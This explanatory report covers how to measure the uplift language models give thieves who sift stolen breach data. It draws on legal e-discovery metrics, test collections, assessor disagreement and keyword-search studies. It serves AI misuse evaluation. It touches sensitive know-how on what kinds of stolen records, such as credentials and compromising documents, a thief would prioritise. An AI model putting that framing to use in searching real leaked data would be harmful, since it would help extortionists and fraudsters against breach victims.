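# Measuring how much language models speed up the search of stolen data, using methods from legal document review

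## What sifting stolen data, document review and uplift mean

Sifting stolen data means searching the many files a thief has copied in a breach for the few worth having. Language models, the text-reading systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do some of that reading. The closest experience for measuring how much time they save comes from lawsuits, where companies have to search their own files for documents that the other side has requested. Since the 1980s, lawyers and information scientists have developed ways to test how well such searches work.

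Stolen data collections are large and mix many kinds of files. In September 2026 Berlin refused to pay a €2 million ransom, and the ransomware group Rhysida put almost 1.4 million of the city's files online, according to Jungco's *Berlin Cyberattack Exposes 1.4M Files on Dark Web* (2026). The files reportedly range from data on state employees to highly sensitive emergency plans, as Coker wrote in *Rhysida Publishes Berlin Government Data After €2m Extortion Demand* (2026). In *After school hacks, ransomware criminals expose kids' private files online*, Bajak, Hollingsworth and Fenn (2023) examined an earlier leak of more than 300,000 files from the Minneapolis public schools. It included complete case files on sexual assaults, one of them 80 documents long, along with medical records, discrimination complaints and employees' Social Security numbers. Brett Callow, an analyst they interviewed,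 said of such leaks that "nobody is looking to see just how bad it all is", though he allowed that somebody might be looking without saying so.

Some thieves search the data they steal. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces a campaign in which the thief exported large volumes of customer records from many companies, then searched them for passwords and access keys. Criminals and spies have also begun to use language models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers data extortion with AI coding agents, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

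Reading everything in order is rarely practical. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013), a survey of the field, reports that reviewers in a 2006 research exercise averaged about 25 documents an hour. At that pace, one person would need about 56,000 hours to read the Berlin files, or 28 years of full-time work. A thief who skims would go faster than a lawyer who has to record a decision on every page, perhaps many times faster, but would still want a way to choose what to open.

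### What the thief is looking for

A valuable record is a file or entry that a thief could turn into money, leverage or intelligence. A test can use this definition only if someone writes down the criteria for what counts as valuable before the search starts. Those criteria depend on who the thief is.

An extortionist needs a few documents damaging enough to convince the victim that publication would hurt. A handful of files like the Minneapolis assault cases may do that as well as a thousand would. A fraudster wants as many identity numbers and payment cards as possible, because each is worth little on its own. The number of entries matters more than the number of files, since a single spreadsheet can hold more entries than all the other stolen files combined. An intelligence service may want one rare item that other sensitive files can't replace. The espionage group in Anthropic's account,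 for instance, stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system.

A search method can serve one of these aims well and another badly, so a single figure for "finding valuable data" will mislead somebody.

### Why e-discovery is the nearest counterpart

E-discovery is the search of electronic files for documents that a party must hand over in a lawsuit or investigation. In American civil cases, either side can send the other a written request for documents. The recipient must make a reasonable search and hand over what it finds, except privileged material such as correspondence with its lawyers. Lawyers call a document that meets the request "responsive". A responsive document corresponds to a valuable record in a search of stolen data.

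Junior attorneys used to do document review by reading documents one at a time. This became too expensive as companies moved from paper to email. Oard and Webber cite one review of 1.6 million documents that needed 225 attorneys. Firms turned to keyword search to reduce the number of documents to read, and then to technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software ranks or classifies documents, usually after learning from human decisions.

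The lawyer and the thief both have to find a few relevant items in a huge collection, using readers whose time costs money. The legal version is especially useful for measurement because each side has a reason to dispute the other's search. A court can punish a party for handing over too little, or for burying the other side in irrelevant documents. The dispute is about an absolute quantity, the share of the collection's relevant documents that the search found. Research on web search has mostly addressed an easier question, whether one system ranks pages better than another.

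The two kinds of search sometimes involve the same files. After a breach, the victim company has to work out whose data the thief took and notify those people. Mayer Brown's *AI for an Eye* (2021) describes this as a large and complex review of material ranging from scanned paper to spreadsheets covering thousands of individuals.

Legal document review and the search of stolen data differ most in how complete the search must be. A lawyer must be able to show that the search was reasonable and that its effort was proportionate to the amount in dispute, though the law does not expect perfection. A thief has no such duty and can stop as soon as the stolen data has paid for the theft. An extortionist may lose no money by missing half of the valuable records.

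American rules also require everything relevant to the request, however dull, whereas a thief cares about the consequential documents. Early in a case, law firms look for "hot documents" that could settle it either way, which is about as close as legal practice comes to the extortionist's search. Researchers have measured this part of legal review least. Oard and Webber found little work on evaluating it as of 2013, and they give a good reason, which is that success is easier to recognise than failure in an exploratory search. The solid numbers come from exhaustive review, which looks more like the fraudster's problem.

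A thief also knows less than the company's lawyers, who can ask employees what a project name or an odd abbreviation means. The thief has only the files to go on, like the party that receives documents in a lawsuit, although that party gets far fewer documents because the other side has already sorted them. Tests with reviewers who know the company well may therefore overstate what an outsider could do, with or without a model.

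### Recall, precision, richness and elusion

Four ratios describe the results of a search, and one example can define them all. A collection holds 100,000 files, of which 500 are valuable. A search flags 1,000 files, and 400 of those are valuable.

| | Valuable | Not valuable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 98,900 | 99,000 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

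Recall is the share of all valuable files that the search found (here 400 out of 500, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged files that are valuable (400 out of 1,000, or 40%). Richness is the share of all files in the collection that are valuable, regardless of what the search flags (500 out of 100,000, or 0.5%). Elusion is the share of unflagged files that are valuable (100 out of 99,000, or about 0.1%).

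Recall and precision trade off against each other. Flagging the entire collection gives 100% recall, but precision falls to 0.5%, the same as the richness. Flagging only one file that is certain to be valuable gives 100% precision but 0.2% recall. Researchers who want a single number often use F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only when both are high. In the example, F1 is 53%.

Low richness makes the search slow. *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2018) explains that if one document in every N is relevant, a reader picking at random must open N documents, on average, to find one. Here N is 200, so a reader who opens 25 documents an hour needs an average of eight hours to find each valuable file. Within the flagged set, one file in every two or three is valuable, so the same reader finds one roughly every six minutes.

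Elusion needs the most care, because it can make a useless search look good. If the search had flagged 1,000 worthless files and nothing else, all 500 valuable files would be among the 99,000 unflagged ones, and elusion would be about 0.5%. Someone could truthfully report that 99.5% of the discarded files held nothing of value, even though the search had found nothing of value either. Oard and Webber warn of this case. Elusion also shrinks when the collection contains more junk. If the original example had 900,000 more worthless system files and the search correctly ignored them all, elusion would drop from 0.1% to 0.01% while recall stayed at 80%. People still use elusion because they can estimate it fairly easily from a random sample of the unflagged files.

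How useful 80% recall is depends on what the thief wants. The extortionist who finds 400 of the 500 damaging files has far more than enough, and would care more about how soon the first good one turned up. The fraudster misses a fifth of the usable data, or much more if the missing files are the big spreadsheets. The intelligence service wants one particular file, and has an 80% chance of finding it if it is no harder to spot than the other 499. But a rare item may well be rare in its wording too, and then the average is a poor guide to the chance of finding it.

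All of these figures also depend on who decided which files were valuable, since competent assessors often disagree. Grossman and Cormack call "naked" recall and precision numbers "essentially meaningless". They argue that a recall estimate is informative only when reported with the method that produced it, and that two estimates are comparable only if they were produced under precisely the same conditions.

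### Uplift

Uplift is how much a language model improves the speed, cost or results of a search over the baseline, which is the best search the same person could do without a language model.

People who study AI risk do not all use "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the conflicting usages. The research organisation RAND applies the term to any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied uplift studies to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI has used the word for the change in performance from one version of a model to the next. That last usage does not help here, because a newer model can be much better than an older one and still give a thief no advantage over ordinary search software.

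*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful definition, that uplift studies measure how much access to a model changes human performance on a task, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The paper calls the name a misnomer because some studies find that access does not improve performance. A test of stolen-data search has to allow for that result, since a model that flags too much, or confidently discards the wrong folder, could slow its user down.

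A language model's recall on a leaked collection doesn't show how much the model helped unless we know what the same person would have found without it. Suppose someone reaches 88% recall with a model in one working day. If they would have reached 85% in the same day with a decent keyword search, the model added very little. If they would have reached 30%, it added a lot, and if they would have reached 92%, it made the search worse. Comparing only the final recall can also miss uplift that is entirely in speed, for example when both searches reach 88% but the one with the model takes two hours and the other takes twenty.

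The choice of baseline can therefore determine the measured speed-up. In the 100,000-file example, reading only the flagged files tak 40 hours, which is a hundred times faster than the 4,000 hours needed to read the whole collection. However, nobody sensible would have read the whole collection. If a keyword search could have narrowed it to 5,000 files containing the same 400 valuable ones, the fair baseline is the 200 hours needed to read those, and the speed-up is fivefold, before counting the time that either search took to set up.

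Studies of biological and chemical misuse have met the same problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, notes that the control group usually has basic internet access but no AI, and that an appropriate baseline may still be hard to simulate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI. In document search, TAR software has learned from reviewers' decisions for well over a decade, and it counts as AI by most definitions. A "no AI" baseline would credit the language model with gains that this older software already offers, so TAR belongs in the baseline wherever the person searching could plausibly obtain and run it.

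Measuring uplift also requires deciding what should improve. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. Murray and colleagues likewise estimate the change in expected damage. A test on documents can measure only the search, which is several steps removed from harm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) sensibly recommends basing the measure on an explicit account of who the attacker is and what the attacker wants. For the extortionist, the measure would be the time until the first few damaging documents appear. For the fraudster, it would be usable records per hour or per dollar, and for the intelligence service, the chance of finding the one item it needs before that item is out of date.

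## Choosing the documents and deciding which are valuable

To measure uplift, a tester needs what information scientists call a test collection: documents that people may lawfully search, a description of what to look for, and an answer key of human judgments about which documents are valuable. The tester scores each search against the answer key. Documents are easy to find, although no public set looks much like the data stolen in a breach. The answer key is harder to produce because assessors often disagree.

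### What the public collections offer

The best-known public set is the email of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The federal energy regulator published it while investigating the company. According to the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015), the usual version has about half a million messages, without attachments, from about 150 people, mostly senior managers. WAC Clearinghouse's *About the Corpus* dates the messages to 1998–2002.

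Tests on the Enron email have to specify which copy they used. *Introducing the Enron Corpus* (Klimt and Yang) reports 619,446 messages before cleaning, while *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) uses 836,165 messages and attachments. Oard and Webber explain that the regulator withheld some messages and later released them again, so copies from different dates differ, and firms that had tried their software on different copies could not easily compare results. Richness, the share of documents that are relevant, was low for the requests that lawyers wrote for a 2009 research exercise on this email, ranging from 0.3% to 1.5% with a median of 0.6%, according to *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026).

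The Enron dataset is an imperfect stand-in for stolen data because it is old and consists almost entirely of email. The usual version also lacks messages that affected employees asked to have removed, presumably including some that an extortionist could have used.

The tobacco archive is larger and older in form. Researchers prepared one version for search experiments, with nearly 7 million scanned business records that came out through lawsuits between American states and the cigarette companies, settled in 1998. Oard and Webber count just over 100 requests with human judgments for it. Some of these requests match very large numbers of documents, so no single richness figure describes the archive. Both the scans and the text that software extracts from them are mediocre. The archive is therefore a fair test for the scanned part of a breach, such as old personnel files, but a poor one for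 the spreadsheets and databases.

The opioid archive is closer to what a thief would copy from an office network today. UCSF's *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker* (2022) lists emails, memos, presentations, sales reports and budgets from the drug company Mallinckrodt. Tasker, writing for the university's library, reports that the whole archive had grown to more than 6 million documents by the end of 2025. The share of responsive documents is known only for one sample of 45,004 Mallinckrodt documents, 7.3% of which an expert labeled responsive. Cormack and Grossman warn that this sample was not random and may not represent the rest.

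Declassified government files are the closest match to what an intelligence service would search. Most are scans of typed or handwritten pages, and most are decades old, since automatic declassification in the United States generally starts at 25 years. Releases range from a few folders to millions of pages. But officials release a file because its secrets are out of date, and they black out the passages that are still sensitive. A test on these scans can measure whether a model can read poor copies and recognise what used to be secret. Richness, the share of documents that count as valuable, depends on the criteria that the tester writes.

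The legal collections are old, but a more serious defect is that their documents came from an earlier search. Oard and Webber point out that such sets result from something like discovery, which skews them in ways that are hard to characterise. By contrast, a thief who copies a whole server also gets system files, holiday photos and several versions of the same slide deck.

Richness, the share of files that are valuable, affects a search's precision. Suppose a search flags 80% of the valuable files and 2% of the worthless ones. In 100,000 files at 7.3% richness, it flags 5,840 valuable files and 1,854 worthless ones, for a precision of 76%. At 0.6% richness, the same search flags 480 valuable files and 1,988 worthless ones, and precision drops to 19%. Someone checking the flagged files then has to open about five to find each valuable one, instead of one or two. A tester who does not know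 the richness of a typical breach should run the search at several levels of richness by mixing in different amounts of worthless office files.

### When the model already knows the story

Enron and the opioid makers are famous, so searchers may already know what to look for in their documents. Grossman and Cormack raised this concern about Enron's email in 2011, when the searchers were people using older software. Vendors were demonstrating their products on the email, and the scandal had produced books and a film, but Grossman and Cormack could not tell what effect this had. Fifteen years later, they raise the same concern about the opioid files, because press coverage of the litigation may make results on them a poor guide to unknown cases.

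A language model may have seen much more of the Enron material than a person has. Carnegie Mellon University put the emails on the open internet, where AI companies gather training text. A model may have been trained on the messages, the commentary on which of them mattered, and perhaps even the published relevance judgments. It could then recognise "Raptor" as the name of a financial structure that hid losses, whereas it would have no such knowledge of a code name in newly stolen data. This inflates the measured uplift, because keyword software doesn't draw on prior knowledge of the scandal, although the person choosing the keywords might.

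A test collection can also become less useful over time even if no model has memorised it, because developers tune their systems on the same judgments year after year and train new models to imitate the earlier top scorers. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) conclude that test collections can expire. They had new assessors relabel a heavily used web-search test from 2019, and some systems scored substantially worse on the new labels. Under the old labels, the best systems had already reached about 0.78 to 0.80 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, close to the score of about 0.81 that the new assessors reached when scored as if they were search systems.

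The obvious remedy is a private collection. The Electronic Discovery Institute, a non-profit founded by e-discovery professionals, built tests that cost millions of dollars and used millions of documents from real legal matters. Oard and Webber report that it generally plans to destroy each collection after use. That keeps the files out of training data but prevents other researchers from checking the labels or repeating the test. A company willing to lend its archive would face the same trade-off, and would probably insist that the model run on its premises.

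Testers can instead invent the files, or have a model write them. They then know which files are valuable and don't expose any real people. But invented archives tend to be too tidy. Real ones are full of duplicates, unfinished drafts, in-jokes and unexplained abbreviations, which cause much of the difficulty in searching them quickly. If the same model writes and searches the files, it may also sort them more easily than it would sort files written by people, because the phrasing is its own.

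As a compromise, the tester can plant invented valuable files in a real, lawful collection. If the search finds 45 of 50 planted files, recall on those files is exactly 90%, and the tester doesn't need to label the rest of the collection. This suits the intelligence service's problem particularly well, because the tester can plant a single rare item, repeat the test with different items and collections, and count how often the search finds the planted item.

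The 90% applies only to invented files, however. People who invent evidence of wrongdoing tend to make it explicit, while real wrongdoers write things like "call me about the thing". A planted email may also have no earlier messages in its thread, or mention a person who appears nowhere else, and a model could flag it for those oddities rather than for its valuable content. Planting many files also raises richness. The host collection has valuable records of its own, too. If the answer key lists only the planted files, a search that finds a genuine password in Enron's email would be scored as less precise, so somebody has to read the other flagged files before counting them as errors.

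An easier option is to replace the names of people, companies and projects throughout the collection, including in signatures and file names, so that the model is less likely to recognise the case. It might still do so from dates, sums of money or the events described. Replacement also breaks links between files when it misses nicknames and initials. Running the same searches on the original and altered files helps to separate the effect of this damage from the effect of lost recognition. For example, suppose the model's recall drops from 85% to 70% on the altered files, while a fixed keyword list, with its names altered to match, drops from 60% to 58%. The keyword list can't recognise the case, so damage to the files probably explains about 2 points of the model's loss, and lost recognition most of the other 13. This estimate is rough, because a model relies on links between files more than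 a keyword list does.

### Why real stolen data is the wrong choice

Leaked files from an actual breach would be realistic and are easy to download, but testing on the Minneapolis school files would mean that more strangers read children's assault cases, and a model provider might receive copies. The people in the files did not agree to this, and asking them would be impractical. In many countries, merely holding or processing such data can be illegal. Researchers who download leaks also enlarge the audience that makes an extortionist's threat effective.

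There is also the scientific objection that nobody could check the result, because a tester could not ethically publish the documents or a detailed answer key. Private collections have the same weakness, but their owners can at least let an auditor examine them.

Lawfully released documents can still harm the people they mention. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) used Enron's email as a substitute for a victim's mailbox, and a model found an executive's affair with another employee. Testers working with public files should therefore report counts and rates and leave out names.

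### Writing down what counts as valuable

Carlini and colleagues divide what a thief might look for into two kinds. "Syntactic" secrets are short strings such as passwords, card numbers and Social Security numbers. "Semantic" secrets, such as the affair, depend on context, which is sometimes spread across several documents.

Criteria for pattern-like items are mostly easy to write, because two people can usually agree on whether a string is a card number. They are more likely to disagree about which items are valuable, so the criteria must cover cases such as an expired card, a password to a test account, or a number that appears in forty forwarded copies of one email. The criteria must also define the unit to count, which for a fraudster should be each distinct usable entry rather than each file.

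Even careful wording leaves many decisions open for items that need judgment. One request in the 2009 exercise on Enron's email was for anything about altering, destroying or retaining documents. A senior lawyer decided that this covered automated warnings that a mailbox was nearly full and the user should delete something. Another request concerned football and gambling on it, and the lawyer in charge included a message from an employee who was leaving early for a stepson's game. Neither decision is obvious from the wording, and neither kind of message would be worth money to a thief.

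Criteria for evidence of wrongdoing should specify who the thief is, what the thief wants, which acts count and how explicit the evidence must be. They should also include examples of documents that qualify and documents that don't. Parry and colleagues gave assessors the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder) without stating the searcher's purpose. One assessor imagined a worried sibling of a patient, and the other imagined somebody with medical knowledge who wanted only the specific types. Agreement among their labels and the original ones was barely more than chance would produce.

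Longer instructions don't always help, though. Oard and Webber describe an experiment in which two assessors labelled one batch of documents using only the request and another using detailed guidelines. The guidelines did not increase agreement. In a separate comparison, law students and library science students agreed with each other about equally well, although the law students believed their training mattered.

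A thief cares how valuable a file is, so grades may be more useful than yes-or-no labels, but people agree on grades much less. In Parry and colleagues' relabelling, agreement between the old and new assessors, on their overlap measure, was 0.45 to 0.48 when the labels were reduced to relevant or not, and 0.11 to 0.19 with four grades. A reasonable compromise is to use yes-or-no labels for recall and then have assessors estimate the value of only the files marked yes.

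Deciding how valuable each file is can change which search scores better. Suppose 10 of 500 valuable files are worth 100 units each and the other 490 are worth 1 unit each, for a total of 1,490. A search that finds 400 of the minor files and none of the major ones has 80% recall but only 27% of the value. An extortionist would prefer a search that finds just the 10 major files, which has 2% recall but 67% of the value.

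Assessors should also label each file separately, even when an email and its attachments form a family, because file labels can be combined into a family label but can't be recovered from one. The organisers of the Enron exercise at first judged each email together with its attachments, and later could not tell whether the email alone was relevant.

### One person to settle the meaning, and a round of appeals

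The exercise was part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where research teams try their systems on shared search problems. TREC's Legal Track ran for six years from 2006, and from 2008 it produced answer keys using a method that a test on stolen data could reuse.

Each request had a "topic authority", a senior lawyer who had volunteered. According to Grossman and Cormack, the topic authority answered the teams' questions about what the request meant, wrote guidelines for the reviewers who labelled the documents, and had the final word in disputes. After the teams submitted their results, law students or professional reviewers labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents. The teams could then appeal against any label they thought wrong. The topic authority ruled on each appeal, and labels that nobody appealed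 against were left unchanged.

The appeals uncovered many plain mistakes. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents from two requests that professional reviewers had labelled irrelevant and the topic authority later ruled relevant. They judged that 65% of the labels were errors under any reasonable reading, including the label on a message whose sender planned to be "shredding" until 11am. Another 31% came from misreading the guidelines, and only 4% were open to argument. Webber, Chandar and Carterette (2012) point out in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* that the teams appealed only when they thought a label was plainly wrong, so these shares probably exaggerate how clear-cut disagreement usually is.

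Appeals can also leave errors uncorrected, because no team had a reason to challenge the label "irrelevant" on a document that no team had found. Valuable documents that every team missed could stay mislabelled, which would make every team's recall look too high.

The way an appeal is presented also matters. In 2009, the teams gave reasons with their appeals and won 78% of them. In 2010, the topic authorities saw the disputed documents without the reasons, mixed with undisputed ones, and the success rate fell to 38%. Oard and Webber offer two explanations, which a tester can't easily tell apart. The reasons may have drawn attention to a passage that the lawyer would have overlooked, or they may have changed the lawyer's idea of what was relevant. When comparing a language model with a baseline, it seems safer to hide both the reasons and the name of the system that flagged the file, because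 the model's persuasive explanations could give it an advantage over a keyword search, which produces none.

The method is slow. In three years, the final labels were never ready in time for the November conference, and TREC eventually ended the task for that reason.

In a test on stolen data, the topic authority would be someone who can think like the thief, perhaps a fraud investigator or a ransom negotiator. That person cannot label a million files. TREC usually labelled only the documents that the competing systems ranked near the top, and treated the rest as irrelevant. Oard and Webber cite studies suggesting that this found up to half of the relevant documents in early collections. Reusing old labels made this way would be a bad way to test a language model, because the model would get no credit for finding a valuable file that no earlier system had ranked highly. Labelling a random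 sample from the whole collection avoids this problem.

### How far assessors disagree

Researchers usually measure disagreement by overlap, the number of documents that both assessors mark relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marks relevant. If one assessor marks four files, another marks three, and two files are on both lists, the overlap is 2 out of 5, or 0.4. Overlap excludes files that both reject because these can make agreement look high even when the assessors disagree about which files are relevant. In the news articles that Webber and colleagues analysed, the original assessor and one of the alternates gave the same label to about 91% of the documents, mostly because both rejected the same irrelevant ones, but their overlap was about 0.3.

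Cormack and Grossman collect the following figures. The comparisons between different reviewers use TREC's news articles and documents from the merger of the telephone companies Verizon and MCI. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) had two teams re-review a sample of the merger documents. The table also includes the overlap between those two teams, which Grossman and Cormack calculated in 2011.

| Who judged | Overlap |
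|---|---:|
| News articles: original assessor and each of two alternates | 0.295 and 0.350 |
| Merger documents: original review and each of two new teams | 0.163 and 0.158 |
| Merger documents: the two new teams with each other | 0.281 |
| A state archivist judging twice, on three questions | 0.602, 0.642 and 0.806 |

The news figures come from the assessors that Voorhees (2000) studied in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, and older papers give them as 0.421 and 0.494. Webber and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the alternates had reread 91% of the articles that the original assessor marked relevant, but only 14% of the rest. The unread articles presumably included more that the alternates would have marked relevant and the original assessor had not, and allowing for those lowers the overlap.

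The archivist's figures suggest a limit on how consistent any answer key can be. Even one expert with a settled idea of the task produced lists that overlapped by only 60–80%. A tester who has one person decide what counts as valuable can hope to raise the overlap from the 16–35% range to roughly that level.

The choice of answer key can change a score by more than most software improvements would. Grossman and Cormack scored one merger team's labels against two keys. Recall was 77.1% against a key in which a senior lawyer had settled the disputes between the two new teams, and 48.8% against the documents that the company had originally handed over.

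The 100,000-file example shows how this happens. The search flags 1,000 files, and the first assessor marks 500 files in the collection as valuable, 400 of them flagged. A second assessor, equally reasonable but with a somewhat broader view of what is valuable, marks 850. They agree on 330, which makes the overlap 0.32. These proportions almost exactly match the opioid sample, where the reviewers rejected 34% of what the expert had marked and the expert rejected 61% of what the reviewers had marked. The split between flagged and unflagged files is invented.

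| | Both mark valuable | Only the first does | Only the second does |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 290 | 110 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 60 | 340 |
| Total | 330 | 170 | 520 |

Recall for the same search depends on whose labels are used. By the first assessor's labels it is 80%, as before. By the second's it is 55% (470 out of 850), although precision rises from 40% to 47%. If only the files that both assessors mark count as valuable, recall is 88% (290 out of 330). A tester who reports one of these numbers should report the others too, or at least have a second assessor label a sample.

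### When a comparison survives the disagreement

Uplift is a comparison, and comparisons depend less than single scores on who labels the documents. Voorhees ranked search systems by their scores under different assessors' labels and found that the order hardly changed. The average correlation between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.938, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. This means that switching from one set of labels to another reversed the order of only about 3% of the pairs of systems. Similar results held for other sets of queries, other measures and other types of assessor, according to a summary slide from TREC.

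This happens because a strict assessor lowers every system's score, and a quirk that favours one system on one query tends to cancel out over the 48 or so queries in the average. The merger teams' results showed the same pattern on a small scale. Their scores fell sharply under the stricter key, but team B still had the higher recall and team A the higher precision.

A test on stolen data may have only one collection and one set of criteria, so there is much less averaging. Changing the assessor can change the size of the gap between two search methods even when the same method stays ahead. Suppose a keyword search in the example finds 300 of the first assessor's 500 files and 380 of the second's 850. The language model leads by 20 points under the first assessor, at 80% to 60%, and by about 10 under the second, at 55% to 45%. If the second assessor's extra files mostly contained obvious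 keywords, the keyword search might find 510 of the 850, or 60%, which would put it ahead of the language model.

Language models seem to make rankings of search systems less stable. When Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment with modern systems, the correlation was still high, at 0.897, but the systems that used large language models, or had learned from their output, changed rank the most. Webber and colleagues likewise warn that rankings are less reliable when people have put a lot of work into a search, including by training a classifier. In TREC's Legal Track, correcting the assessors' errors changed the relative scores of such searches considerably.

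Cormack and Grossman point out that a language model can win a comparison for reasons unrelated to its technology. Whoever writes the model's instructions has some idea of what counts as relevant, and the model scores well if that idea happens to be close to that of the expert who made the answer key. A fair test would give the person instructing the model and the person running the baseline the same written criteria and the same chance to question the topic authority, and would let neither of them write the answer key.

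## How well keyword search and human reviewers do

A thief without a language model can search stolen files by keyword or read them. Researchers have measured both methods on legal documents, starting with keyword search in the 1980s. Keyword searchers missed far more relevant documents than they realised, although some later teams did much better. Human reviewers, whom lawyers had long treated as the gold standard, also missed many relevant documents and flagged many irrelevant ones.

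### The lawyers who thought they had found 75%

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested keyword search on the files of a real lawsuit. A company had loaded just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, into IBM's search system STAIRS to prepare its defence. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later identified the case as a $237 million dispute over the building of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system. STAIRS looked for words and combinations of words, such as two terms in the same sentence, much as simple keyword software does today.

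The company's two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned each request into queries. The lawyer then read copies of the results, graded each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for as many more searches as needed. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the documents in the first three grades, the share the lawyers said they needed.

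Blair and Maron then had to estimate what the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be impractically large. Instead they sampled where missed documents were most likely to be. Blair explains that if a successful query required the terms A, B, C and D, they looked at documents that contained some of those terms but not all four. These documents fall into 14 groups, one for each combination of terms, which don't overlap with each other or with the documents already found. The lawyers judged random samples from these groups without knowing that the documents came from the evaluators.

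Blair and Maron calculated results for 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Average precision was 79%, but average recall was only 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and just one search reached the 75% recall that the lawyers believed they had achieved. The 20% average is an upper limit because the estimate leaves out relevant documents outside the sampled groups. Blair and Maron thought they might have found fewer than half of the relevant documents that the searches missed.

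The lawyers could not easily notice the problem because they saw only the retrieved documents, and about four out of five of those were useful. When searchers easily find something useful, they assume that they have found nearly everything, a mistake that Blair, borrowing a term from the information scientist Don Swanson, calls the "fallacy of abundance". Other searchers have made the same mistake with newer software. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2009 experiment by Dostert and Kelly in which most participants thought they had found about 51–60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%.

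Evaluators can make the same mistake. Blair points out that a careless search for missed documents finds few of them and so produces a high recall figure. IBM claimed that its internal studies showed 80–90% recall for STAIRS.

### Why the searches missed so much

The searches missed documents mainly because people described the same thing in different words. For one request, the lawyers wanted everything about an accident, and the paralegals searched for that word along with several names. People who were critical of what had happened wrote "accident", but those who might be to blame preferred phrases like "unfortunate situation". The minutes of one meeting began with "We all know why we're here". In another search, the key phrase was "trap correction", but other documents called the same thing the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" or the "air truck". The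 evaluators spent more than 40 hours tracing these alternative names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

The paralegals could at least ask the lawyers what they meant, and all four knew the case. A thief searching a stranger's files would have to guess such names or come across them while reading.

The size of the collection lowered recall further. A single common word could return more than 10,000 documents, so searchers required additional words to reduce the number, and each one excluded some relevant documents. Suppose any given search term appears in 70% of the relevant documents. A query that requires one term has 70% recall, but a query that requires five has only 0.7⁵, or 17%, if the terms occur independently. Blair and Maron also multiplied by a 70% chance that the searcher thinks of each term, which brings recall below 3%. That estimate seems too low, because a searcher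 who forgets to require a term gets a broader query. Words about the same subject also tend to appear together, and searchers can combine the results of several queries, both of which raise recall. But requiring more terms still lowers recall, and queries with four or five required terms were not uncommon in the test.

The best-known objection came from Gerard Salton, a pioneer of automatic text search. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986), he accepted the figures but argued that they were typical of narrow queries, and that the lawyers could have raised recall by searching more broadly. His evidence came from Medlars, the US National Library of Medicine's search service, which covered more than 700,000 documents. Its narrow searches had 19% recall and 80% precision, almost the same as in the lawsuit. Its broadest searches had 89% recall and 20% precision, and each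 returned only 500 to 600 documents.

Medlars was probably easier to search broadly because it covered all of biomedicine, so most of its documents had nothing to do with any particular question. Salton acknowledged that this variety probably helped. In the lawsuit, every document had some connection to the case, and a search for one company's name returned more than 5,000. Salton had a stronger argument against Blair and Maron's preference for indexes compiled by people, because they had not tested one on the same documents.

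By Salton's argument, a single pair of recall and precision figures doesn't describe everything a keyword searcher could do in a test on stolen data. The keyword baseline should allow for both an extortionist's narrow search and a fraudster's broad one.

### Six years of shared tests

Blair and Maron's study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, so few researchers could afford to repeat it. TREC's Legal Track later spread the work among research teams and volunteer assessors.

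The first year tested the method lawyers were then using in many lawsuits, where the two sides negotiated a list of search terms. *TREC-2006 Legal Track Overview* (Baron, Lewis and Oard, 2006) describes how the organisers imitated this with invented lawsuits and real documents from the tobacco archive. For each request, one person played the side asking for documents and another the side holding them, and the two negotiated a Boolean query, which combines words with operators such as AND, OR and NOT. Six research teams also searched the archive, mostly with ranked retrieval, in which software lists documents in order of how well they match a query. Finally, a professional searcher of tobacco documents looked for about 100 relevant documents per request that software was likely to miss.

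Across 39 requests, the negotiated queries found an average of 57% of the known relevant documents. The professional searcher found another 11%, and the other systems found the remaining 32%. These figures compare one query with the combined results of more than 30 searches, so they don't show that ranked retrieval was better. Assessors read only some of the results, so the 57% isn't a true recall figure either. The negotiated queries returned anywhere from 1 to 128,195 documents.

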